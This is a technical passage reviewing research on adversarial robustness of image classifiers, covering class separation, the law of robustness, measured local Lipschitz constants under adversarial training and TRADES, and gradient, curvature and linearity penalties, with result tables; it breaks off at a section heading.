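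The theorem covers an attack of radius ε if the classes lie more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for the closest pair of images with different labels in each of four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine classes. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Training to training | Test to training | Training to training, random labels |
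|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every distance exceeds 2ε. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance allows r = 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation radius, and gives the distance score a Lipschitz constant of about 9.4. Yang and colleagues calculated these figures after leaving out a few duplicated images with conflicting labels. One SVHN image appeared in the training set as both a 1 and a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images had the same problem.

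### Limits of the separation argument

The last column of the table weakens the argument, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass the 2ε test even with random labels. Yang and colleagues assigned these labels to show that real classes lie further apart than arbitrary groups of images, which is true. But a distance classifier would also have perfect robust accuracy on the randomly labelled images that define it, although nobody can predict a random label for a new image. A finite set of photographs can pass the test easily because two photographs with 3,072 pixel values each nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them.

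The theorem also covers every image the distribution could produce in each class, whereas the table covers only a sample. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but not increase it, so the measured separation is an upper bound on the true one. In the NeurIPS reviews of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), as the final version is titled, one reviewer doubted that uncurated photographs are separated at all, since lighting varies and objects hide one another. The same reviewer objected that the distance classifier needs the entire training set at test time.

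*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the practical version of the distance classifier, which gives each test image the label of the nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance. The classifier was right on 78.92% of MNIST digits but only 18.23% of CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10%. (Another table in the paper lists the error rates, 21.08% and 81.77%, under the heading "accuracy".) Proximity in ℓ∞ is a poor guide to class on CIFAR-10 because two images of the same class can differ by the full range of a pixel value, while the closest images of different classes are only 0.211 apart.

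Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the input space, but their experiment shows only that one simple rule, nearest neighbours, fails with 50,000 stored photographs. Neural networks given the same pixels classify correctly more than 90% of the time, so the failure of nearest neighbours does not rule out a robust and accurate function.

Yang and colleagues included the test images when training standard networks, and accuracy under attack on those images reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. These architectures can therefore represent a function that is robust on both the training and test images. But such networks can also memorise random labels, so the result does not show that the training images alone contain enough information to find that function.

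### Network size and the law of robustness

For CIFAR-10, a distance classifier has to store 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, about 154 million numbers. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, the universal law of robustness, arrives at the same count from another direction. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, states it for a function with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs. If its average squared error is below the noise level by an amount τ, then, up to logarithmic factors, its global Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is at least of the order of

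τ · √(nd/p).

A fit whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the data grow therefore needs about nd parameters, though far fewer may be enough to fit the labels.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, which means a smooth function of a random input almost always takes a value close to its average. A function that fits the labels more closely than the noise level must have deviations from its average that correlate with the random noise. A smooth function has only small deviations, so any particular one is very unlikely to match the noise, and with few parameters there are not enough different functions to make a match likely. Fitting the labels this closely therefore requires more parameters or a steeper function.

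This is a possible reply to Yang and colleagues, because a robust classifier might exist but need a larger network than the one in use. However, the law applies to ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, which the separation argument excludes. If the classes do not overlap, each image determines its label, so the noise level is zero. No function can fit below that level, so the law gives no bound.

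The law also gives a weak bound at realistic network sizes. Park and colleagues used a network with 36 million parameters, for which √(nd/p) is about 2 on CIFAR-10. Peter's version gives all its constants explicitly, without trying to make them tight. With the noise at its maximum and an isoperimetry constant of 1, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of such a network is below about 0.002. The law describes how smoothness scales with network size but gives no useful lower bound for a particular classifier.

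Work from 2026 extends the law to more cases. Peter covers predictors with several outputs, such as classifiers. The bound keeps its original rate if it uses the sum of the outputs' squared Lipschitz constants, but loses a factor of the square root of the number of outputs if it uses one constant for them all. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes a limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations. Each neuron adds a kink to the function, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L at a kink, so a small L limits the effective weights however large the actual ones are. With m neurons, the constant must be at least of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke constructed counterexamples to the law for three-layer networks with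 unbounded weights.

For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) again arrives at about nd parameters. A smaller classifier that fits its training data must have either a steep score function or low confidence in its answers. This result is closer to what a certificate requires, because it combines the margin and the Lipschitz constant. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound by Wu, Huang and Zhang that does not require isoperimetry and grows like n^(1/d), and shows that the bound keeps this order when the loss is the worst case over a perturbation ball. For CIFAR-10, where n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the growth is negligible. For functions with small error, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius.

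Size alone does not make a network smooth. Peter cites work in which random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stayed fragile no matter how many parameters they had.

### How the search measures steepness

For each test image, Yang and colleagues searched the perturbation ball for the point x′ where the outputs had changed most in proportion to the distance, then averaged the results:

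average over i of max over x′ of ‖f(x_i) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x_i − x′‖∞.

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the logits, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. The search works like PGD but follows the gradient of this ratio instead of the loss. It takes ten steps of size ε/5, where ε is the dataset's usual radius.

The margin certificate needs no correction factor when the Lipschitz ratio uses the ℓ1 norm of the change in outputs, because that norm already adds the fall in one logit to the rise in another.

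The ratio always compares x′ with the original image. This is enough for a margin certificate, but the model's output may change faster between two other points in the ball, so even a perfect search would give only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

Besides ordinary training, AT and TRADES, Yang and colleagues tested two penalties aimed at smoothness. Gradient regularisation (GR) penalises the loss gradient at each training image, and locally linear regularisation (LLR) penalises the difference between the loss and its straight-line approximation. The networks are 40-layer wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 50-layer residual networks for Restricted ImageNet. Accuracies are in per cent, and the attack is ten-step PGD.

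| Training | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD | SVHN, constant | SVHN, under PGD | Restricted ImageNet, constant | Restricted ImageNet, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 149.82 | 2.66 | 32,228.51 | 7.90 |
| GR | 28.53 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 40.83 | 17.67 | 886.75 | 62.07 |
| LLR | 94.68 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 61.64 | 28.04 | 4,795.66 | 52.54 |
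| AT | 26.23 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 13.03 | 55.10 | 287.97 | 82.22 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 18.75 | 50.88 | 2,144.66 | 79.89 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 10.15 | 54.37 | 396.67 | 82.28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 5.20 | 58.12 | 200.90 | 82.13 |

AT reduced the measured constant 16-fold on CIFAR-10 and 112-fold on Restricted ImageNet. Raising β in TRADES from 1 to 3 to 6 lowered the constant at every step on all three datasets, and also on MNIST with two different networks. This consistency is good evidence that the TRADES penalty itself lowers the measured value. On CIFAR-10, ranking the seven networks from lowest to highest constant gives almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest accuracy under attack. Only two neighbouring pairs are swapped, and the rank correlation is 0.93.

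Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that ten steps of PGD cannot establish true robustness. Yang and colleagues had also run a stronger attack, which targets each wrong class in turn for 20 steps. It lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the AT network from 43.51% to 42.11% and that of the TRADES network with β = 6 from 48.58% to 46.05%. LLR's accuracy fell more, from 22.05% to 14.58%. The reviewer accepted the robustness figures after reading these results.

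Each figure comes from a single training run. The appendix lists two AT networks for SVHN, both trained without dropout, with Lipschitz constants of 13.03 and 16.51, so differences of about a quarter between methods may be due to chance.

### Similar constants, different robustness

Yang and colleagues conclude that smoother networks are mostly more robust and that any robust classifier should be smoother than an ordinary one. Smoothness does correlate with robustness, but the measured Lipschitz constant predicts robustness poorly in several comparisons.

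On CIFAR-10, GR and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant (28.53 and 28.01), but their accuracies under PGD are 21.32% and 43.66%. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has a constant over seven times that of AT, yet its accuracy under attack is only 2.3 points lower. Its constant is also more than twice that of the GR network, but it is almost 18 points more accurate under attack. A third NeurIPS reviewer pointed to this case and to a small MNIST network where TRADES with β = 6 had the lowest constant, 2.87, but was less robust than the AT network, whose constant was 8.84. Yang and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to underfitting, since the TRADES network classified only 97.50% of its clean training digits correctly.

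Data augmentation provides another exception. When Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without randomly cropping and flipping the images, AT produced the smoothest of the seven networks, with a Lipschitz constant of 16.90 and an accuracy of 33.09% under PGD. TRADES with β = 1 had a higher constant, 30.79, but also a higher accuracy, 38.06%. With augmentation, the AT network's constant rose to 26.23 and its accuracy under PGD rose to 43.51%.

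The same thing happened with robust self-training, which adds the ordinary loss to the AT loss. As the weight on the AT term rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the CIFAR-10 constant rose from 20.61 to 22.92 to 23.95, and accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 38.17% to 39.29% to 40.06%. In an artificial regression problem with 40 training points, AT more than halved the constant relative to ordinary training, but the error under attack almost doubled.

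Such cases are possible because the constant depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit of the TRADES network with β = 6 by 33 would make it slightly steeper than the ordinary network without making it less robust. A fair comparison needs the margins, which the tables do not include. The GR network may have smaller margins than the TRADES network with a similar constant, or its steepness may vary more between images. Gradient masking may also have caused the search to underestimate the constant.

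Rescaling cannot explain the whole difference between ordinary and robust training. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to nearly 49%, so the steepness must have fallen relative to the margins on many images. The figures do not show how much of the 33-fold reduction came from rescaling.

The correlation also arises partly from how the two quantities are measured. Yang and colleagues note that measuring the constant and attacking the network both involve searching for the direction in which the outputs change most. Their two searches use the same number of steps and the same step size. If following the gradients fails to find that direction in one search, it is likely to fail in the other, and the network will appear both smooth and robust.

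### One average for 10,000 images

If the TRADES constant of 13.05 were a true upper bound for every CIFAR-10 test image, the logits could change by at most 13.05 × 0.031, or about 0.40, in total within the radius of 0.031. Any image that the network classified correctly with a logit gap above 0.40 would keep its label under every allowed perturbation. This is a modest requirement, since with two classes a gap of 0.40 corresponds to probabilities of about 60% and 40%.

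Accuracy falls from 84.46% to 48.58% under PGD, so the attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one on at least 35.88% of the test images. For each of these images, either the gap is at most 0.40 or the true ratio is higher than 13.05.

An average is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because it does not show how the constants vary or which margins they go with. If 64% of the images had a ratio of 3 and 36% had a ratio of 31, the average would still be about 13, but the first group would need a gap of only 0.09 to be safe and the second would need 0.96.

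Local ratios can also vary widely in other measurements. *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (2025) reports them for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 without a robust objective, using the ℓ2 norm for inputs and outputs. The median was 0.0006, the mean 0.0111 and the maximum 0.2492. The mean is about 18 times the median, so a minority of steep cases determines it. The maximum is about 22 times the mean.

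*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a network during training whenever the distance between two outputs exceeds L times the distance between the inputs, where L is a chosen limit. On MNIST, with L set to 0.032, the ratio of output distance to input distance averaged 0.028 over sampled pairs, but 25% of the pairs exceeded L. On CIFAR-10, with the same L, the mean was 0.081 and 95% of the pairs exceeded the limit. The pairs came from random noise around the training images, so a search for the worst pairs would presumably have found larger ratios. The paper stresses that the mean is not the network's Lipschitz constant.

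### Generalisation gaps and dropout

If the classes are separated and the architectures are large enough, the lost accuracy must come from training. Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training and test images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the gap was 6.19 points for the ordinary network, 16.33 for AT and 14.47 for TRADES with β = 6. Under PGD attack, the gap was 49.94 points for AT and 42.65 for TRADES. The AT network correctly classified about 93% of the attacked training images but only 44% of the attacked test images.

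These networks come close to the robust function that Theorem 4.2 guarantees, but only around the images they trained on. A lower constant did not reliably come with a smaller gap. GR's constant was similar to AT's, but its gap under attack was only 3.94 points because it was not very robust even on the training images. More and colleagues prove that a smooth function can make a gap unavoidable. If a function fits noisy labels with error below the noise level and is nearly flat around the training inputs, its training error stays low under attack, but its test error cannot fall below the noise level.

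Yang and colleagues then trained with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. They used the stronger attack. Each cell gives the value without dropout, then the value with it.

| Training | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, under attack | SVHN, constant | SVHN, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 26.23 → 31.59 | 42.11 → 41.31 | 16.51 → 11.68 | 49.22 → 52.44 |
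| Robust self-training | 23.80 → 34.45 | 40.06 → 38.66 | 23.17 → 17.59 | 47.58 → 50.37 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 → 14.69 | 44.53 → 46.38 | 10.15 → 4.99 | 49.41 → 57.11 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 → 8.13 | 46.05 → 49.72 | 5.20 → 3.30 | 52.82 → 58.53 |

TRADES benefited most from dropout. With β = 6, its gap under attack shrank from about 43 to 26 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 24 to 6 on SVHN, while clean accuracy rose slightly on both. According to the paper's text, dropout lowered the Lipschitz constant for every method, but its table shows that the constant rose for AT and robust self-training on CIFAR-10.

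In six of the eight comparisons, dropout lowered the local Lipschitz constant and raised accuracy under attack. In the other two, it raised the constant and lowered accuracy under attack, so these exceptions strengthen the link between smoothness and robustness. Each comparison keeps the training objective fixed, which removes one source of differences in logit scale. But dropout may still change the margins, and there are only eight pairs of single runs.

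### Later measurements

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, applied the formula from Yang and colleagues to an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Their method, SEAT, is a low-compute form of AT that attacks with a single gradient step and penalises departures of the loss from a straight line. The table gives their results for six methods.

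| Training | "Lower bound" | "Upper bound" | Accuracy under PGD, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 22.14 | 282.15 | 44.23 |
| TRADES | 8.88 | 106.93 | 49.39 |
| RS-FGSM | 414.04 | 2,878.52 | 0.00 |
| GAT | 21.52 | 266.33 | 43.54 |
| GradAlign | 20.24 | 267.37 | 47.19 |
| SEAT | 19.46 | 254.48 | 53.06 |

The headings are misleading, because neither column contains a proven bound. For the "upper bound", Li and Yu searched for the largest ratio in each ball, as Yang and colleagues had done, so the true maximum can be higher. For the "lower bound", they searched for the smallest ratio, which is a poor measure of steepness because every network has directions in which its outputs barely change.

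The table shows that TRADES is much smoother than SEAT, with a largest ratio less than half that of SEAT, although Li and Yu describe SEAT as both the smoothest and the most robust of the six. SEAT has higher accuracy than TRADES under PGD, but in their separate benchmark with AutoAttack, TRADES has the higher accuracy, at 46.4% compared with 44.3% for SEAT. The apparent exception to the link between smoothness and robustness may therefore come from a weak attack.

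The RS-FGSM network is a clear case in favour of the link. It also trained on single-step attacks, but its robustness collapsed during training, and its constant was ten times that of the AT network. Smaller differences are less informative. When Li and Yu varied the strength of the SEAT penalty from zero to the setting they chose, the largest ratio fell by only 9%, from 286.64 to 260.11, while accuracy under attack rose from 46.29% to 52.47%. At the weakest non-zero setting, both went up. (The "gap" they report beside these figures is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, and not the difference between training and test images.)

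Both groups measured a constant for TRADES between a third and a half of the AT value, so the ordering has held up across two architectures. But the absolute values differ: for AT, one paper reports 26.23 and the other 282.15, using the same formula and dataset. The networks and training schedules differ, and the searches may too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the tenfold difference is real. A reported constant is hard to interpret without details of the search.

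Park and colleagues reported far smaller constants for networks trained on CIFAR-10: 0.0319 for an ordinary network, 0.0089 for AT and 0.0036 for their own method, adversarial feature alignment (AFA). AFA trains the network to place attacked images close to clean images of the same class in its internal representation. They did not include TRADES in this comparison. Their "upper bound" is the largest ratio found in ten runs of a 20-step search, so it is again a lower bound on the true maximum.

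These values cannot be compared directly with those of Yang and colleagues. Park and colleagues define the network's output as probabilities instead of logits, but this cannot be the only difference. PGD fooled their ordinary network on every test image within 8/255. Reversing a confident prediction changes the probabilities by at least about 1 in total, which gives a ratio of at least 32 in the norms that Yang and colleagues used. A value of 0.0319 must therefore reflect other norms or units, which the formula does not specify. In the table, AT reduced the constant by a factor of 3.6.

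The accuracies beside these constants refer to the points where the search found the steepest change, not those a normal attack finds. The ordinary network still classified 46.92% of the steepest-change points correctly, although PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The steepest direction therefore often does not change the label, because the outputs can change a great deal while the correct class still scores highest.

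On CIFAR-100, AFA had a higher Lipschitz constant than AT (0.0623 against 0.0493) but was more robust, with 19.02% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 14.57%.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified upper bounds on local constants, so its results don't depend on a search. It compares an ordinary network with one trained under a penalty on the Jacobian. At every radius tested, the second network had smaller bounds and failed less often under attack. This is the same association seen with constants found by search, but the training method was neither AT nor TRADES.

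## Experiments that change smoothness directly

Smoother networks are usually more robust, but this correlation does not show that smoothness causes the robustness. Adversarial training and TRADES both train on attacked images, which might make a network smoother and separately stop it from relying on fragile details. A more direct test is to add a smoothness penalty to ordinary training and measure the resulting robustness.

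Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived a condition that shows what such a penalty could act on. Let g be the margin. No perturbation of size up to ε can change a correct label if

g(x) > ε ‖∇g(x)‖q + ω(ε),

where ω(ε) is the furthest that g can fall below its straight-line prediction within that distance. A small gradient at the image is therefore not enough. The margin must also be large, and it must stay close to the straight line.

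### Penalising the gradient

In their version of gradient regularisation, Finlay and Oberman minimise

Loss(x) + (λ/2) ‖∇Loss(x)‖q².

The first-order version of AT contains the gradient norm unsquared because the attacker can move anywhere in the ball without penalty. If the attacker's objective instead includes a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(2c), then to first order the best perturbation has length c times the gradient norm, and the attacker's net gain is c/2 times the squared norm.

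Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with a gradient penalty resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. This is a weak test, because the attacker never uses the gradients of the network under attack. The method often did worse against direct attacks. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, gradient regularisation had about half the accuracy of adversarial training.

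Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, closed most of this gap on ImageNet. They started from a pretrained Swin Transformer, a vision transformer, and trained it for 100 epochs on

0.8 · Loss(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) ‖∇Loss(x)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the pixel values. The network saw only natural images, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for AT and zero for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of AT, at 77.78% against 77.20%, and each training step took 63% of the time.

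Two checks suggest that the robustness is real. Doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the AT network, but 54% under PGD using its own gradients. If those gradients were misleading, the examples from the AT network would probably have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

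### Why the activation function matters

The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no kink at zero. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version with the gradient penalty and with AT. Accuracies are in per cent, under AutoAttack at 4/255 where stated.

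| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, attacked | AT, clean | AT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation gained about 23 points for the penalty and 1 to 2 points for AT. With the penalty, the ReLU network could not classify even clean images, so the optimisation had failed. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating the network twice, and the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero. At this penalty strength, smooth networks also failed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

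Finlay and Oberman nevertheless report results competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 using ordinary ReLUs. They avoid the second differentiation by estimating the gradient from the change in loss over a small step. A finite step averages the gradient over nearby kinks in the loss, which may explain why their version could train.

Adversarially trained networks often lose accuracy on attacked test images late in training, a problem called robust overfitting. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that activation functions with low curvature, including some that are not smooth, largely prevent this.

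### What happens away from the image

At the test images, the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient averages 0.31 for both the penalised Swin Transformer and the AT network, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The AT network is still 4.5 points better under AutoAttack, so gradients measured only at the images are not enough to predict the difference in robustness between the two.

The difference appears away from the images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradient along the line from each of 1,000 images to an attacked version of it. The gradient grew for both networks, but it grew faster for the one trained with the penalty, and that network's curvature also grew faster. This growth in the gradient is the ω(ε) term in Finlay and Oberman's condition, which a penalty at the image does not control.

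### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied how fast the loss gradient changes. They fine-tuned ordinary networks on adversarial examples and computed the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends in different directions, and fine-tuning made them much smaller.

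To see why bending matters, suppose that the loss near an image is exactly quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, G the ℓ2 norm of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that the smallest adversarial perturbation is then at least

(G/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1 ).

With c = G = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is close to 0, 0.5 at ν = 4, and 0.25 at ν = 24. The image has the same loss and gradient in all three cases, so greater curvature alone reduces the guaranteed distance. A real network's loss is only roughly quadratic, so the formula is an approximation.

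They then asked whether low curvature was the main effect of AT or a by-product of something else. Their test was a penalty called CURE, which fine-tunes an ordinary network on

Loss(x) + γ ‖∇Loss(x + hz) − ∇Loss(x)‖².

Here γ is the penalty strength and h is the step length. The direction z is the sign of the loss gradient, scaled to length 1, because the loss tends to curve most in roughly that direction. Training penalizes the change in the loss gradient between x and x + hz, but does not minimize the loss at x + hz itself.

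After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from zero to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training (AT). A larger network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with AT. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the larger network's CURE result only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving 44.5%. CURE therefore achieved 83% to 90% of AT's accuracy under 20-step PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or imperfect tuning may explain the remaining gap.

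### Penalising departures from a straight line

CURE compares gradients at two points chosen in advance. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) instead searches the whole ball for the point where the loss departs most from its straight-line prediction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define this largest departure as

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | Loss(x + δ) − Loss(x) − δ·∇Loss(x) |.

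By the triangle inequality, the loss at any point in the ball differs from the loss at x by at most |δ·∇Loss(x)| + γ(ε, x). LLR penalises both parts:

Loss(x) + λ γ(ε, x) + μ |δ*·∇Loss(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest departure. As in AT, gradient steps search for δ*, so training uses a lower bound on the true γ.

The idea came from varying the number of PGD steps in AT. With one or two steps, γ on CIFAR-10 was around 10, and the trained networks had zero accuracy under a strong attack. With four steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was 45.91%. Sixteen steps raised accuracy only to 46.14%. The training attack thus had to be strong enough to produce a nearly linear loss.

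LLR produced robustness with a weaker search. A network trained using LLR with two search steps kept 44.50% accuracy under the strong attack, whereas one trained using AT with two steps kept none. With one step, LLR reached only 1.60%.

For the main comparison, Qin and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods on the same architecture with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. The untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and the multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn. Both use 200 steps and 20 random starts.

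| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.11 | 56.76 | 53.96 | 48.79 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 51.63 | 50.46 | 49.48 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 52.99 | 51.13 |

AT is the most robust method under the weakest attack but third under the strongest. It loses eight points between them, while the other methods lose two or three. A study that stopped at the 20-step attack would have ranked AT above LLR.

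On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under the untargeted attack was 47.00% with LLR and 39.70% with AT, and training took 7 hours with LLR and 36 with AT. Qin and colleagues measured these accuracies on 1,000 images and left out the multi-targeted attack on ImageNet because of the compute it required. At 16/255, accuracy under attack was about 6% for both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than AT's.

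### Wider networks

Another way to change smoothness is to keep the training method and change the network. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained 34-layer networks of several widths on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy and perturbation stability, which is the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not that class is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is correct and stable.

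The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, and the attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack.

| Training | Width | Clean | Stability | Under PGD | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 62.7 |
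| TRADES, β = 6 | 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 64.5 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 63.8 |
| TRADES, β = 18 | 10 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 | 68.6 |
| AT | 1 | 77.30 | 66.48 | 47.99 | 62.1 |
| AT | 5 | 85.82 | 62.23 | 50.87 | 59.3 |
| AT | 10 | 85.62 | 61.62 | 50.12 | 58.5 |

With β fixed at 6, wider TRADES networks gained clean accuracy but lost stability, which raising β restored. The best β for accuracy under PGD attack was 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. Earlier work had tuned β on small networks and reused it on large ones, which lowered the widest network's accuracy under attack by more than 2 points. Accuracy also improved under AutoAttack, where the widest network reached 54.73% with a rule that adjusts β during training, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network.

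Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation. The last column supports this for AT but not for TRADES. The narrow TRADES network made stable but wrong predictions on 21.5% of the images, and the widest did so on only 13.1%. The wider networks are therefore less stable at β = 6 because they make fewer stable mistakes, while correct predictions survived perturbation about equally often at every width.

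Their theoretical explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. In these networks, each weight moves so little during training that the network stays close to its random starting state, which is easier to analyse. For a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m neurons, they prove that, with high probability, the loss gradient in a small ball around an input is at most of order √(mH). Making the network ten times as wide therefore raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2.

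This is only an upper bound, so it allows wider networks to be steeper but doesn't show that they are. It is also compatible with the law of robustness, which gives a lower bound on steepness that falls as networks grow. Better evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who recorded the largest loss gradient along a ten-step attack throughout TRADES training and found that it was generally larger in wider networks.

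### Choosing a Lipschitz constant in advance

The penalty in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, which names a Lipschitz constant L in advance, applies to the embedding φ, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final classifier. For a training image x and a noisy copy x′, it is

max( 0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L² ‖x − x′‖² ).

If this were zero for every pair in the relevant region, a classifier that tolerates changes of size r in the embedding would tolerate changes of size r/L in the image. In practice, many pairs still break the limit. Raising the weight on the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the share of violations on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 40%, and clean accuracy fell from 78% to 67%. On MNIST, the same change reduced violations from 87% to 4%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

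The experiment tested three final classifiers on each of two embeddings, one with the penalty and one without. Two classifiers were linear, and the third stored one prototype image per class and chose the class whose prototype was nearest in the embedding. On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a label, from 0.91 to 1.79 for the linear classifiers and from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average for the prototype classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty. The paper contradicts itself about the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 under PGD, reporting a clear improvement for small perturbations in one passage and none in another.

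The three classifiers share each embedding, so its smoothness alone cannot explain why their robustness differs. The penalty also does not constrain the final classifier, and a linear layer can undo the effect of a smaller embedding by using larger weights. The attacks were fairly weak, with one random start and no AutoAttack. In preliminary runs, the attack maximised a loss that included the Lipschitz penalty, an easy mistake to make, and this made the networks seem much more robust than they were.

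### Confidence at a point

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that confidence at an image places no limit on steepness around it. For any chosen values, there is a classifier whose margin at x is above the first, whose loss there is below the second, and whose local Lipschitz constant is above the third. Their example has two logits. The second is always zero, and the first is

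A − n · (distance moved in a fixed direction u).

The margin A at x and the Lipschitz constant n can be set independently. With A = 20 and n = 1,000, the loss at x is about two billionths, but a move of 0.02 changes the label.

The example is linear, so the gradient of the logit at x would reveal the steepness, but softmax shrinks the gradient of the loss to about 0.000002. A penalty on the loss gradient at natural images could therefore be almost zero for this very fragile classifier. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did obtain robustness, so training need not end in such a solution, but their penalty does not rule it out.

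Asante and colleagues used the idea to choose which images to train on adversarially. They scored each image by how much the logits changed under an augmentation such as a crop or a shift, relative to the change in the pixels, and attacked only the 20% with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 38.49%, compared with 31.95% for a random 20%, 31.92% for margin-based selection and 36.09% for adversarial training on every image. The comparison with random selection is good evidence that the score picks useful images. However, a crop or shift usually changes pixels by far more than 8/255, so the score does not measure steepness inside the attacked ball.

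### Cause or by-product

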